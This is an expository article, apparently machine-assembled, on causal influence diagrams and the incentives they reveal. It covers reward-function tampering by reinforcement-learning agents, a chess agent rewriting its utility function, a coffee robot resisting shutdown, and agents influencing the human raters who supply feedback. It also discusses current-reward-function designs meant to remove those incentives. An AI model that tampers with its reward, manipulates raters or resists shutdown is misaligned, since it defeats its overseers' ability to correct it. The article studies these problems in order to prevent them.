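# Reward-tampering incentives and instrumental control incentives in causal influence diagrams

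## Agents, rewards and causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, what it is trying to maximise, and other relevant parts of its environment. Its arrows show which of these affect which others, and what the agent knows when it decides. Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. AI safety researchers use them to represent a machine learning system's situation and work out which parts of that situation the system could gain by influencing.

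An agent may have no reason to rewrite its reward function, the program that scores its behaviour, and still have reason to control its off-switch or gather resources. Why can the first incentive disappear while the second stays, and does the second amount to seeking power? People have long worried that agents will seek power because many goals are easier to reach with more influence over the world, as Everitt, Hammond and colleagues explain in the opening post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*.

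The framework dates from 2019, when researchers at DeepMind released the first preprints. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) treated problems with a single decision, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) expressed the main proposals for safe AI in one notation. The mature versions came in 2021. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the formal definitions and proofs, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applied the diagrams to agents that interfere with their own reward. The framework is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its problem in causal influence diagrams, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision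 Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering among the safety problems that researchers have modelled with them.

### Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and learns to act in ways that increase their total. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines the "agent" as the learner and decision maker and the "environment" as everything outside it. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of how the two interact.

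Time runs in steps, from 1 to some final step $m$. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $S_t$, and the agent takes an action $A_t$. A transition function $T(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t=s, A_t=a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. Every state comes with a reward $R_t$, a real number. The agent's policy, written $\pi(A_t \mid S_t)$, is its rule for acting: for each state, it fixes the probability of each action. An optimal policy is one that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

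$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m\right]$$

In this model, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues assume that the agent can choose its actions freely, that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the "Markov" property), and that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. They also assume that the sets of states, actions and rewards are finite, though possibly very large, but say their arguments do not rely heavily on this. What counts as a state depends on the use. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it could be the position of the dirt and the furniture. For an agent that deals with the wider world, they suggest the state of the entire universe.

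Their running example is much smaller. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld an agent walks around a small board that holds three rocks, one diamond and a goal area. It pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from the neighbouring cell. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \#\text{diamonds in goal area} - \#\text{rocks in goal area}.$$

The agent collects this amount at every step, so its total is higher the sooner the diamond reaches the goal area. In a ten-step episode, if the diamond enters the goal area at step 5 and stays there, the total is 6. If a rock also enters at step 8 and stays, the agent loses one point at each of the last three steps and finishes with 3. The best policy is to move the diamond in by the shortest route and keep the rocks out.

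### Observed and intended reward

Textbook treatments assume that the designer can assign a reward to each state so that an agent with the highest total has also done the job. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. For example, the designers of a recommendation system may want it to show people useful things, while the program that scores it counts clicks.

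The reward is written as $R(S_t; \Theta)$, where the parameters $\Theta$ determine which reward function is in force. $\Theta_*$ denotes the parameters of the intended reward function, and $\Theta_t$ those of the implemented reward function, the program that computes the reward at step $t$. In the gridworld, the intended parameters are plus one for a diamond and minus one for a rock. If a programmer swapped the two signs by mistake, then with two rocks and no diamond in the goal area, the observed reward would be 2 and the intended reward −2. An agent that maximises observed reward would keep collecting rocks.

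The programmer makes that kind of mistake. But the program that computes the reward runs on a physical computer, so the agent's actions might also alter it. Inappropriate influence of this kind is called reward-function tampering. It is impossible in the plain gridworld, because the reward formula stays the same whatever moves the agent makes.

### Nodes, arrows and information links

*Agent Incentives* defines a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph with three types of node. In a directed acyclic graph, every connection is an arrow, and no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, have real-number values, and the agent maximises their expected sum. All other variables are chance nodes, usually drawn as circles. *Agent Incentives* calls them "structure nodes".

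An arrow into a chance node or a utility node is causal, which means the variable at its tail can affect the variable at its head. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, drawn as a dotted line, which means the agent knows the variable at its tail when making the decision. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. A policy may depend on the decision's parents but on no other variable in the diagram.

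A fitness tracker example from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues shows why a diagram needs both causal arrows and information links. A machine learning system recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve a person's fitness (the utility). The right intake depends on how physically active the person is, but the system cannot measure activity and has only a step count. Causal arrows run from activity to step count, from activity to fitness and from the recommendation to fitness. A single information link runs from step count to the recommendation. Activity matters a great deal to fitness, but the recommendation can reflect it only through the step count.

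For the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, three time steps are enough to show the pattern.

| Node | Type | What it stands for | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | chance | starting positions of agent, rocks and diamond | none |
| $R_1$ | utility | diamonds minus rocks in the goal area at step 1 | from $S_1$ |
| $A_1$ | decision | the first move | information link from $S_1$ |
| $S_2$ | chance | positions after the first move | from $S_1$ and $A_1$ |
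| $R_2$ | utility | diamonds minus rocks at step 2 | from $S_2$ |
| $A_2$ | decision | the second move | information link from $S_2$ |
| $S_3$ | chance | positions after the second move | from $S_2$ and $A_2$ |
| $R_3$ | utility | diamonds minus rocks at step 3 | from $S_3$ |

There is no third action, since the episode ends with the third state. A longer episode repeats the same pattern. The agent needs to see only the current state, because the Markov property makes the past irrelevant to an agent that knows the rules. If the agent did not know the rules, the modeller would add hidden parameters with arrows into the states and rewards but none into the decisions. The modeller would also need information links into the decisions from earlier states, actions and rewards, since these provide evidence about the parameters.

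A directed path is a route through the graph that follows the arrows forwards. For example, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ is a directed path because the first move changes the board, and the board determines the reward. Two paths lead from the first move to the last reward. Along $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, the effect of the first move on the board persists. Along $A_1 \to S_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, the first move changes what the agent sees and therefore what it does next. No path leads from $A_1$ to $R_1$.

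A utility node need not match any physical part of the machine. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". A system may receive no reward signal after training, but the node is still justified if treating the system as a maximiser of that reward predicts its behaviour well.

### Interventions

"Causal" here has a meaning that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One variable causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. An intervention, written $\text{do}(X=x)$, sets $X$ to the value $x$ from outside, cuts $X$ off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. It can affect only the descendants of $X$, which are the nodes that directed paths from $X$ can reach.

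Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, use a garden sprinkler to explain the difference between seeing and doing. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green if the sprinkler is on, and turns green with probability 30% if it is off. Someone who sees green grass should raise their probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3)$, about 59%. Someone who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 30%. Turning the sprinkler on does make the grass green. A table of how often the two occur together could not distinguish these cases, because it does not record which one causes the other.

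Questions about what would have happened instead need a more detailed model. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the grass is green, and we want to know whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. We have to change only the sprinkler and hold fixed everything else that was true that day. A structural causal model makes this possible because all its randomness comes from outside variables, and a fixed rule determines every other variable from its causes. In the garden, the outside variable is rain. Suppose the sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and the grass turns green only from rain or the sprinkler. Since the sprinkler was on, there was no rain, so the grass would not have been green with the sprinkler off.

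### Structural causal influence models

A causal influence diagram shows which variables may depend on which, but it contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model adds them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues define it as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P \rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram. The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains one outside variable for each node, and these variables account for all the randomness that the diagram leaves out. $P$ is their probability distribution, under which they are independent of one another. The set $\mathbf{F}$ contains one function for each node that is not a decision, which computes the node's value from its parents and its outside variable.

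A decision node has no function until the agent supplies one, called the policy. Once the policy is in place, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can intervene on any variable and compute what the utility would have been. In the gridworld, the functions for $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the rules of movement, and the reward functions compute the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. If every push succeeds, the exogenous variables for those nodes have no effect.

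The theorems in *Agent Incentives* cover models with one decision, but the three-step gridworld has two. To apply them, one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, or fix in advance how the agent will act later and study only the first decision.

### What a path permits

If no directed path leads from $X$ to $Y$, then $X$ cannot affect $Y$, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. In the gridworld, the first move cannot change the first reward, regardless of the size of the board or the value of a diamond. If there is a directed path, then $X$ can affect $Y$ in at least one model with that graph, but not necessarily in all of them. For example, replacing the gridworld's scoring rule with a program that always returns zero leaves the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ in the diagram, but no move then affects the reward.

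A diagram alone can likewise rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. An instrumental control incentive is roughly a reason to influence a variable as a means to utility, and it requires a path from the decision through that variable to a utility node. A graph with such a path "admits" the incentive, meaning that at least one model with that graph has it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an agent lacks an instrumental goal.

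The analysis depends heavily on which arrows the modeller leaves out, because an absent arrow is a strong claim about the world. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues say that a path should run from $X$ to $Y$ exactly when an outside change to $X$ could affect $Y$. If the diagram omits a real influence, a proof that the agent has no incentive is still valid for the diagram but may be false of the machine. *Agent Incentives* concedes that the method cannot compare the strength of two incentives and that it needs the causal relations to be known, though it argues that many of these relations follow from how engineers built the agent and its objective. That seems right for the reward program, which someone wrote, but it is less reassuring about the rest of the world, which nobody designed.

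The modeller also decides how finely to divide the world into nodes. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a summary by Everitt, Carey and colleagues of the work up to 2021, leaves this choice open. The modeller picks variables for the decisions, the objectives and any other aspects that seem relevant. For a real machine, the single node $S_t$ could contain the off-switch, the agent's resources and the memory that holds its reward program. A path through $S_t$ then shows only that the agent may have reason to influence something in that node. To find out whether this could be the reward program or the off-switch, the modeller has to split the node and give each part its own arrows.

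## What an instrumental control incentive is

Even when a diagram gives the off-switch or the reward program its own node, we still need to define what counts as an incentive to influence it. The framework's first definition, from 2019, covered everything an agent would like to change, including things it could not affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, although none of its moves brings that about. The paper proposed the "control incentive" to capture the incentives that actually shape a policy. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, renamed it the instrumental control incentive. A 2021 progress summary by Everitt and colleagues summarizes it as covering whatever an agent is both interested in controlling and able to control.

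### Clicks and opinions

The standard example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for the clicks it gets. The posts are the decision $D$, the user's opinions after seeing them are a chance node $O$, and the clicks are the utility $U$. Arrows run from posts to opinions, from opinions to clicks, and from posts directly to clicks, since people click on some posts more than others regardless of their opinions. The designers want the system to show posts that match the user's interests without polarising the user to get more clicks.

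Suppose the system can show political posts, which agitate the user, or apolitical posts, which leave the user calm. The following invented click numbers illustrate the definition.

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 4 | 5 |
| Political posts | 3 | 8 |

The system can reach only two of these four cells: apolitical posts with a calm user, which earn 4 clicks, and political posts with an agitated user, which earn 8. The optimal policy is therefore to show political posts.

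How much of that result depends on the change in the user's opinions? Comparing 8 with 4 does not answer this, because the posts differ as well as the opinions. The comparison has to change the opinions and leave the posts alone. That takes a nested counterfactual, written $U_{O_d}$, which one computes from the inside out:

1. Take a particular user, which in the model means fixing the values $\varepsilon$ of all the outside variables.
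2. Ask what opinions this user would have had if the system had made some other decision $d$, here apolitical posts. This value is $O_d(\varepsilon)$, and in the example it is "calm".
3. Go back to the policy the system really follows. Set the user's opinions to "calm" by intervention, and let everything else, including the choice of posts, run as usual for the same user.
4. Count the clicks. A calm user who sees political posts clicks 3 times, so $U_{O_d}$ is 3.

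The policy earns 8 clicks with its real effect on the user's opinions and 3 without it, so there is an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. The calculation relies on a combination that never occurs in practice, a calm user who is shown political posts. The definition therefore needs a structural causal influence model, because a table of what happens after each decision would not include that combination.

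### The definition

In a model with one decision, an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ exists in a decision context $\mathrm{pa}_D$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\right]$$

where $d$ is some alternative decision. The decision context is whatever the agent observes before it acts, and $U$ is the sum of all the utility nodes. In words, expected utility changes when $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$ while everything else follows the policy. Statisticians who study mediation know this difference as a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through one particular intermediate variable.

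The expectation matters when users differ. Suppose one user in five stays calm whatever the system shows. Political posts then get 8 clicks from each of the other four users and 3 from the fifth, an average of 7, which is still more than 4. Holding everyone's opinions at "calm" lowers the average to 3. The whole difference comes from the four users the system can influence, since the fifth gives 3 clicks in both calculations.

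The words "every optimal policy" also matter. Suppose the original version of the example had a third option, recipes, which every user clicks 8 times regardless of their opinions. Recipes and political posts would then be equally good. The recipe policy gets its clicks whatever users believe, so the incentive on opinions would disappear, but an optimal system could still choose political posts and agitate its users. When there is no incentive on a variable, the agent doesn't need to work through it to perform optimally, but it still might.

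Carey and colleagues' definition requires that, for every optimal policy, the two expectations differ for some alternative decision in some context of positive probability. The context and decision may vary from policy to policy. Later statements of the definition leave this detail implicit.

The journal-length version of *Agent Incentives*, which is the third chapter of the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), also revises the definition so that the incentive can apply to a set of variables at once. Suppose an agent can charge two batteries with a single action and needs only one of them to finish its task. Resetting either battery to "empty" doesn't affect the task, because the other still works, so there is no incentive on either battery alone. There is an incentive on the pair, because the task fails if both are reset. An analyst who checks the variables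 in a particular model one by one can miss such an incentive.

### The path criterion and its proof

Checking the definition directly requires knowing every function and probability in the model, which a designer rarely does. Everitt and colleagues therefore proved a criterion that needs only the diagram. A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

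In the recommender's diagram, the user's opinions meet the criterion because a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. Clicks also meet it because they are the utility. The fuller version of the example adds a node for the user's original opinions, which shape the later ones. Posts cannot change what the user thought before seeing them, so no path leads from the decision to that node, and no choice of numbers for the diagram could create an incentive on it.

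The soundness half of the proof shows that without such a path there is never an incentive. If there is no path from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value under $d$ as it already had, so "resetting" it changes nothing. If there is a path from the decision to $X$ but none from $X$ to any utility node, resetting may change $X$ but cannot affect the utility. Either way, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ for every value of the outside variables, so their expectations are equal too. Carey extends the argument to sets. If no member of the set lies on such a path, then the members that the decision can affect have no path to any utility node, so resetting the whole set still has no effect on the utility.

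Completeness is the claim that wherever there is a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. The proof constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the agent had chosen 0, $X$ would have been 0. Setting $X$ to that value while the agent still chooses 1 lowers the utility to 0, because the remaining variables copy $X$. This change in utility shows that the incentive exists.

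The soundness half is the useful one for safety, because an engineer who has the arrows right can rule out an incentive without estimating any probabilities. Completeness means that no other test based on the graph alone could rule out more. But the completeness proof uses a bare chain of copies built for the purpose, which is not evidence of how the real recommender's users behave.

### What a path leaves open

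Carey notes that nobody has established how often the incentive is present when the graph admits it. When a graph permits two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent in almost all models with that graph. Carey expects that similar arguments might work for incentives but does not supply one. Even if someone proves such a result, "almost all" would refer to models with arbitrary functions. Engineered systems contain many thresholds, constants and backups, like the pair of batteries above, and these can prevent one variable from affecting another even when the graph has a path between them.

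A path also doesn't show how large the incentive is. If a calm user clicked 7.99 political posts on average instead of 3, the incentive on opinions would still exist by the definition, though the system would gain very little from agitating anyone. The size can be calculated from the numbers in a full model as the difference between the two expectations, but the definition requires only that this difference is not zero.

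An instrumental control incentive also doesn't specify a direction, which is easy to overlook because the word "incentive" suggests something the agent wants to bring about. The definition uses $\neq$, not $<$. If the example is changed so that a calm user clicks 9 political posts and agitation lowers the number to 8, political posts are still the system's best choice, since apolitical ones earn 4. Resetting the user to "calm" now raises the clicks from 8 to 9, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions even though agitation reduces clicks. Inferring from "there is a control incentive on the off-switch" that "the agent will try to stop people from using it" therefore requires an assumption about direction that the graph does not supply.

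The result also depends on which part of a machine the modeller treats as the agent. Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, considers a system trained by Q-learning, which estimates the expected reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and the reward is its utility, the path from its action to the next state and on to the reward satisfies the criterion. If only the inner routine that picks the highest estimate is the agent, its utility is that estimate, which depends on the present state and the action but not on the next state. There is then no path to utility through the next state, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

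Yet the machine is the same in both diagrams, and Carey concedes that its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward in the second as in the first. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the second diagram is a misleading guide to risk because it makes the estimate look like a fixed feature of the world, when training shaped it to track the reward. When someone claims that a design has no control incentive, it is therefore worth asking where its utility node came from.

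### Value of control and response incentives

An instrumental control incentive differs from positive value of control, which a variable has if the agent's best expected utility would rise when it could set that variable by any rule it liked. The resignation in the chess example is similar, because the program would benefit from it. Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. Illness keeps students away, which lowers their results, so the lecturer would gain from being able to prevent it. But the lecturer's decision doesn't affect who falls ill, so illness has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. Attendance does have an instrumental control incentive, because putting the lecture online changes attendance, which affects the results.

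Value of control is what more influence over a variable would be worth to the agent, while a control incentive concerns the influence the agent already has. At the level of graphs, a control incentive is roughly value of control plus the ability to act on it, but this fails in particular models. In the original recommender example, the system already reaches the best of the four cells, an agitated user with political posts. The power to set opinions directly would add nothing, so opinions have zero value of control, even though the system would lose 5 clicks if it lost its influence on them. If the example includes the one user in five who stays calm, opinions do have value of control, because the power to agitate that user as well would raise the average from 7 to 8.

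A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change the agent's decision. The graph admits a response incentive if a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after removing the information links that cannot help the agent, given everything else it observes. For example, the number of graduate students in the class can have a response incentive because it affects attendance and the lecturer knows it when deciding. Illness cannot have one because the lecturer finds out about it only after deciding.

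| Concept | What it is about | Path it requires | Lecture example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of control | whether the agent would gain from setting the variable at will | from the variable to utility, after deleting useless information links | student illness |
| Response incentive | whether every optimal policy reacts to the variable | from the variable to the decision, after the same deletion | number of graduate students |
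| Instrumental control incentive | whether the decision changes expected utility by way of the variable | from the decision through the variable to utility | attendance |

Carey applies response incentives to a university that predicts applicants' grades. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race influences which high school people attend, and the school influences their education and later grades. Gender doesn't affect grades in this example, so its information link can be removed. The link from high school stays, which leaves a path from race to the prediction. If there is a response incentive on race, every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race would sometimes change the predicted grade. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the path.

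Designers of an off-switch want the agent to have a response incentive on the shutdown instruction, so that it obeys, but not an instrumental control incentive, which would lead it to influence whether the instruction comes. In a diagram with one decision, no variable can have both incentives, because it would have to be both upstream and downstream of the decision, forming a loop. Modeling an agent that first influences the instruction and then reacts to it therefore requires at least two decisions.

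### Intention

When people say that an agent tries to control something, they usually mean that it intends to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in the same kind of model. The idea is that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other policy would make that policy just as good. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were certain to arrive anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows it will burn.

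In symbols, suppose the agent follows $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat\pi$. Leaving aside a refinement that restricts the outcomes to particular random circumstances, the central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_\pi}\right]$$

where $Y$ is a set of variables and $Y_\pi$ means that they take the values they would have had under $\pi$. The set must contain the outcome in question, and no smaller set may satisfy the condition. Without that last requirement, an irrelevant side effect could count as intended just by being in the set. Larger sets are needed because people often act for several reasons. Someone who gives to charity in order to help others, to impress friends and to pay less tax might not give for any one of these alone.

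The definition also covers means to an end. Suppose a robot fetches coffee by getting beans, running the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. If any of these steps were certain to succeed without its help, the robot could skip it, so Ward and colleagues count each step as intended, including resisting shutdown. They therefore regard intention as a formal account of instrumental goals.

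They also proved that intention has the same path criterion as the control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome of a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility, and for every graph with such a path, there is a model and a policy under which the agent intends the outcome. Without such a path, there can be neither intention nor a control incentive. Their theorems, like those in *Agent Incentives*, cover a single decision.

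But intention and control incentives can still differ within a model. For intention, the model represents what the agent believes, while control incentives normally refer to the world as it is. Suppose a man plans to murder his uncle, then runs over a pedestrian without knowing it is him. He does not intend to kill his uncle in that moment. Intention also depends on the policy the agent actually follows, whereas a control incentive must exist under all optimal policies. Finally, intention applies to a particular outcome, such as a patient's survival, while a control incentive applies to the variable "whether the patient survives".

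Even with one optimal policy and perfectly accurate beliefs, the answers can differ. In the original table, if the user is guaranteed to be agitated and the system shows apolitical posts, it gets 5 clicks, compared with 8 for political posts. Guaranteeing the agitation therefore doesn't make apolitical posts as good as political ones, but guaranteeing the 8 clicks does, so the smallest sufficient set contains the clicks and leaves out the opinions. By this definition, the system intends the clicks but not the agitation, even though it would lose 5 of its 8 clicks without the agitation. If apolitical posts also got 8 clicks from an agitated user, the system would intend the agitation.

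Carey suggests making sense of this by distinguishing "additive" from "subtractive" intent. Ward and colleagues' definition is additive because it starts with the rejected policy and adds the effect that the chosen policy would have had. A subtractive definition starts with the chosen policy and removes its effect, and intent is present if the chosen policy then does no better than the rejected one. In the recommender example, political posts without agitation earn 3 clicks, fewer than the 4 from apolitical posts, so subtractive intent is present.

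Carey considers the subtractive version closer to the control incentive, and the example supports this, but the two can still differ. If a calm user clicked 6 political posts, the system would get 2 fewer clicks without the agitation, but political posts would still get the most clicks. The system would then have a control incentive without subtractive intent. Calling a control incentive "what the agent is trying to influence" is therefore a fair first approximation, but too strong for an argument that depends on the agent's reasons.

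For trained systems, whose beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also define a version of intention that observers can test from behaviour.

### More than one decision

These theorems cover only agents that make a single decision, but most agents that worry safety researchers make many. The value of influencing something now can then depend on what the agent does at its other decisions. Carey illustrates this with a lock whose combination is 9, 9. The agent sets the two digits in separate decisions and earns 1 if the lock opens. If it has set the first digit to 9, the second decision has a control incentive on the second digit, because that digit determines whether the lock opens. If it has set the first digit to 8, there is no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next.

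Whether there is an incentive on the second digit depends on which policies one allows for the other decision. Carey distinguishes four cases, in which an incentive exists under all policies, under all optimal policies, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy. Each implies the next. There is an incentive on the second digit under all optimal policies, because they all set the first digit correctly, but not under all policies. The versions restricted to optimal policies seem natural for a fully trained agent. The versions that also consider non-optimal policies are safer for an agent that may still make mistakes elsewhere.

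We can rule out all four at once by choosing the decision of interest, turning every other decision into a chance node, and looking for the usual path. If no such path exists, no policy at the other decisions can create the incentive. If one exists, some policy there could create it, but that policy need not be optimal.

This extension still assumes a single agent whose policy nothing else in the environment predicts. If an overseer can predict the agent's policy and react before the agent acts, the policy influences the overseer even though no arrow leads from the decision to anything the overseer does. Carey warns that in such cases incentives might arise even where the single-agent criterion rules them out, and leaves the full analysis to future work. This matters for any proof that an agent cannot gain by influencing the people who supervise it, since supervisors do try to predict what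 a system will do.

In the gridworld from the previous section, turning the second move, $A_2$, into a chance node makes $A_1 \to S_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ an ordinary causal path through the agent's own next move. The graph therefore admits an incentive at the first decision to control the second. This is harmless in the gridworld, where it means walking to a square from which the next push is a good one. It becomes serious when the first action can change the reward function that guides the second.

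## How reward-tampering incentives arise and how they are removed

In the plain gridworld, the agent cannot change the reward function. To study tampering, Everitt and colleagues gave the reward function's parameters $\Theta_t$ their own node at every step, so the observed reward for a given state, $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, can change while the intended reward, $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, stays the same. A distribution $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$ describes how the implemented reward function changes from one step to the next. It depends on $\Theta_*$ because users correct the function towards what they want, and on the state and action because the agent may tamper with it.

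An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences $\Theta_t$ by breaking a condition that its users rely on. Users hope that, under these conditions, the function will come to match their intentions. The conditions typically include that the agent alters neither the function's code nor the feedback that trains it. An agent that asks its user for a correction also influences $\Theta_t$, but this isn't tampering because it breaks none of the conditions. A plain Markov decision process contains no such conditions and doesn't mark any part of the environment as the reward function, so tampering cannot be defined in it.

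In the new diagram, the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ runs from the first action to reward without passing through the state of the board. By the path criterion, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on $\Theta_2$. The designers want the agent to earn its reward only along paths such as $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, because the user benefits from what is on the board and rarely from the contents of the reward program. A standard agent may have reason to use either path. It has no reason to tamper if, for example, its reward function already gives every state the highest possible reward.

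Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, so a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that activated it and forgot to eat and sleep. Developers also train many reward functions on human feedback, so an agent could influence the people who provide it. In a later post of the series on causal foundations, Ward, Everitt and colleagues observe that a rater's preferences lie on the path from a system's behaviour to its feedback, even if a second AI system advises the rater.

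### A gridworld with a user

The gridworld for this problem has a user and two parameter tiles, one for diamonds and one for rocks. The reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\#\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\#\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either $+1$ or $-1$, and its sign flips when the agent steps on its tile. Stepping on the user's tile sets both parameters to their intended values, $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. Both parameters start with the wrong sign, so the agent earns reward for rocks. The user relies on the agent not to walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles.

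An optimal standard agent breaks these conditions. It sets both parameters to $+1$ and then collects everything on the board, rocks included.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent would get around most defences like isolating or encrypting the reward program, so they look for designs in which the agent has nothing to gain by tampering. They trace the main idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its goals. He proposed that it use its current reward function to evaluate simulated futures. Daniel Dewey, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring discussed versions of this method in 2011.

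A standard agent at step $k$ chooses its action to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)\right]$$

and a current-reward-function agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)\right].$$

The two sums differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. The first scores each future state with the function in place when that state arrives, so the agent can raise the score by changing the function. The second scores every future state with the function in place at step $k$. Since $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent chooses $A_k$, no path leads from $A_k$ to $\Theta_k$. The agent might still do better if it could change $\Theta_k$. In the terms of the previous section, $\Theta_k$ can have value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

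Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed how badly the first objective can go wrong. They imagined a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Utilities in their model lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later ones count for less, so the total can never exceed

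$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum is 10. The command guarantees this total whatever happens on the chessboard, so it is an optimal move for an agent that evaluates the future with its future utility function. Such an agent is called "hedonistic". In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving after the change, so that nobody can change the function back.

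Under the second objective, the function that counts wins would score the games played after the command. An agent with no reason to win would probably lose those games, so the command looks like a mistake. This reasoning assumes that the agent foresees how it will play once its goal has changed, which not every current-reward-function agent does.

### Whether the agent predicts its own change of mind

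A current-reward-function agent can reverse course when its reward function changes. In the gridworld, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, have its reward function corrected, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time inconsistency, the "TI" in the names of the two designs. A TI-considering agent predicts that each of its later actions will follow the reward function in place at that time. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present function will guide all its later actions, then replans at the next step with whatever function it has by then.

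In this invented example, the board has one rock and one diamond, ten steps remain, and the parameters still have their wrong initial values. The agent can take one of three routes. The middle columns give the total that each type of agent expects from each route, and the last column gives the reward the designers intended.

| Route | What happens | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring | Intended reward |
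|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | The user corrects the parameters, and the agent has the diamond in the goal area for the last 6 steps | 6 | −6 | 7 | 6 |
| Around the user | The parameters stay wrong, and the agent has the rock in the goal area for the last 5 steps | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Over the diamond parameter's tile, avoiding the user | Both parameters are +1, and the agent has the rock and the diamond in the goal area for the last 4 steps | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

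The standard agent takes the third route because the altered reward function will give it 2 points a step. The TI-considering agent foresees that if it passes the user, it will collect the diamond, which loses a point a step under its current reward function. It therefore walks around the user and collects the rock. The TI-ignoring agent takes the route past the user because it is the quickest way to the rock. It expects to have the rock in place for 7 steps, but the user's correction makes it collect the diamond instead.

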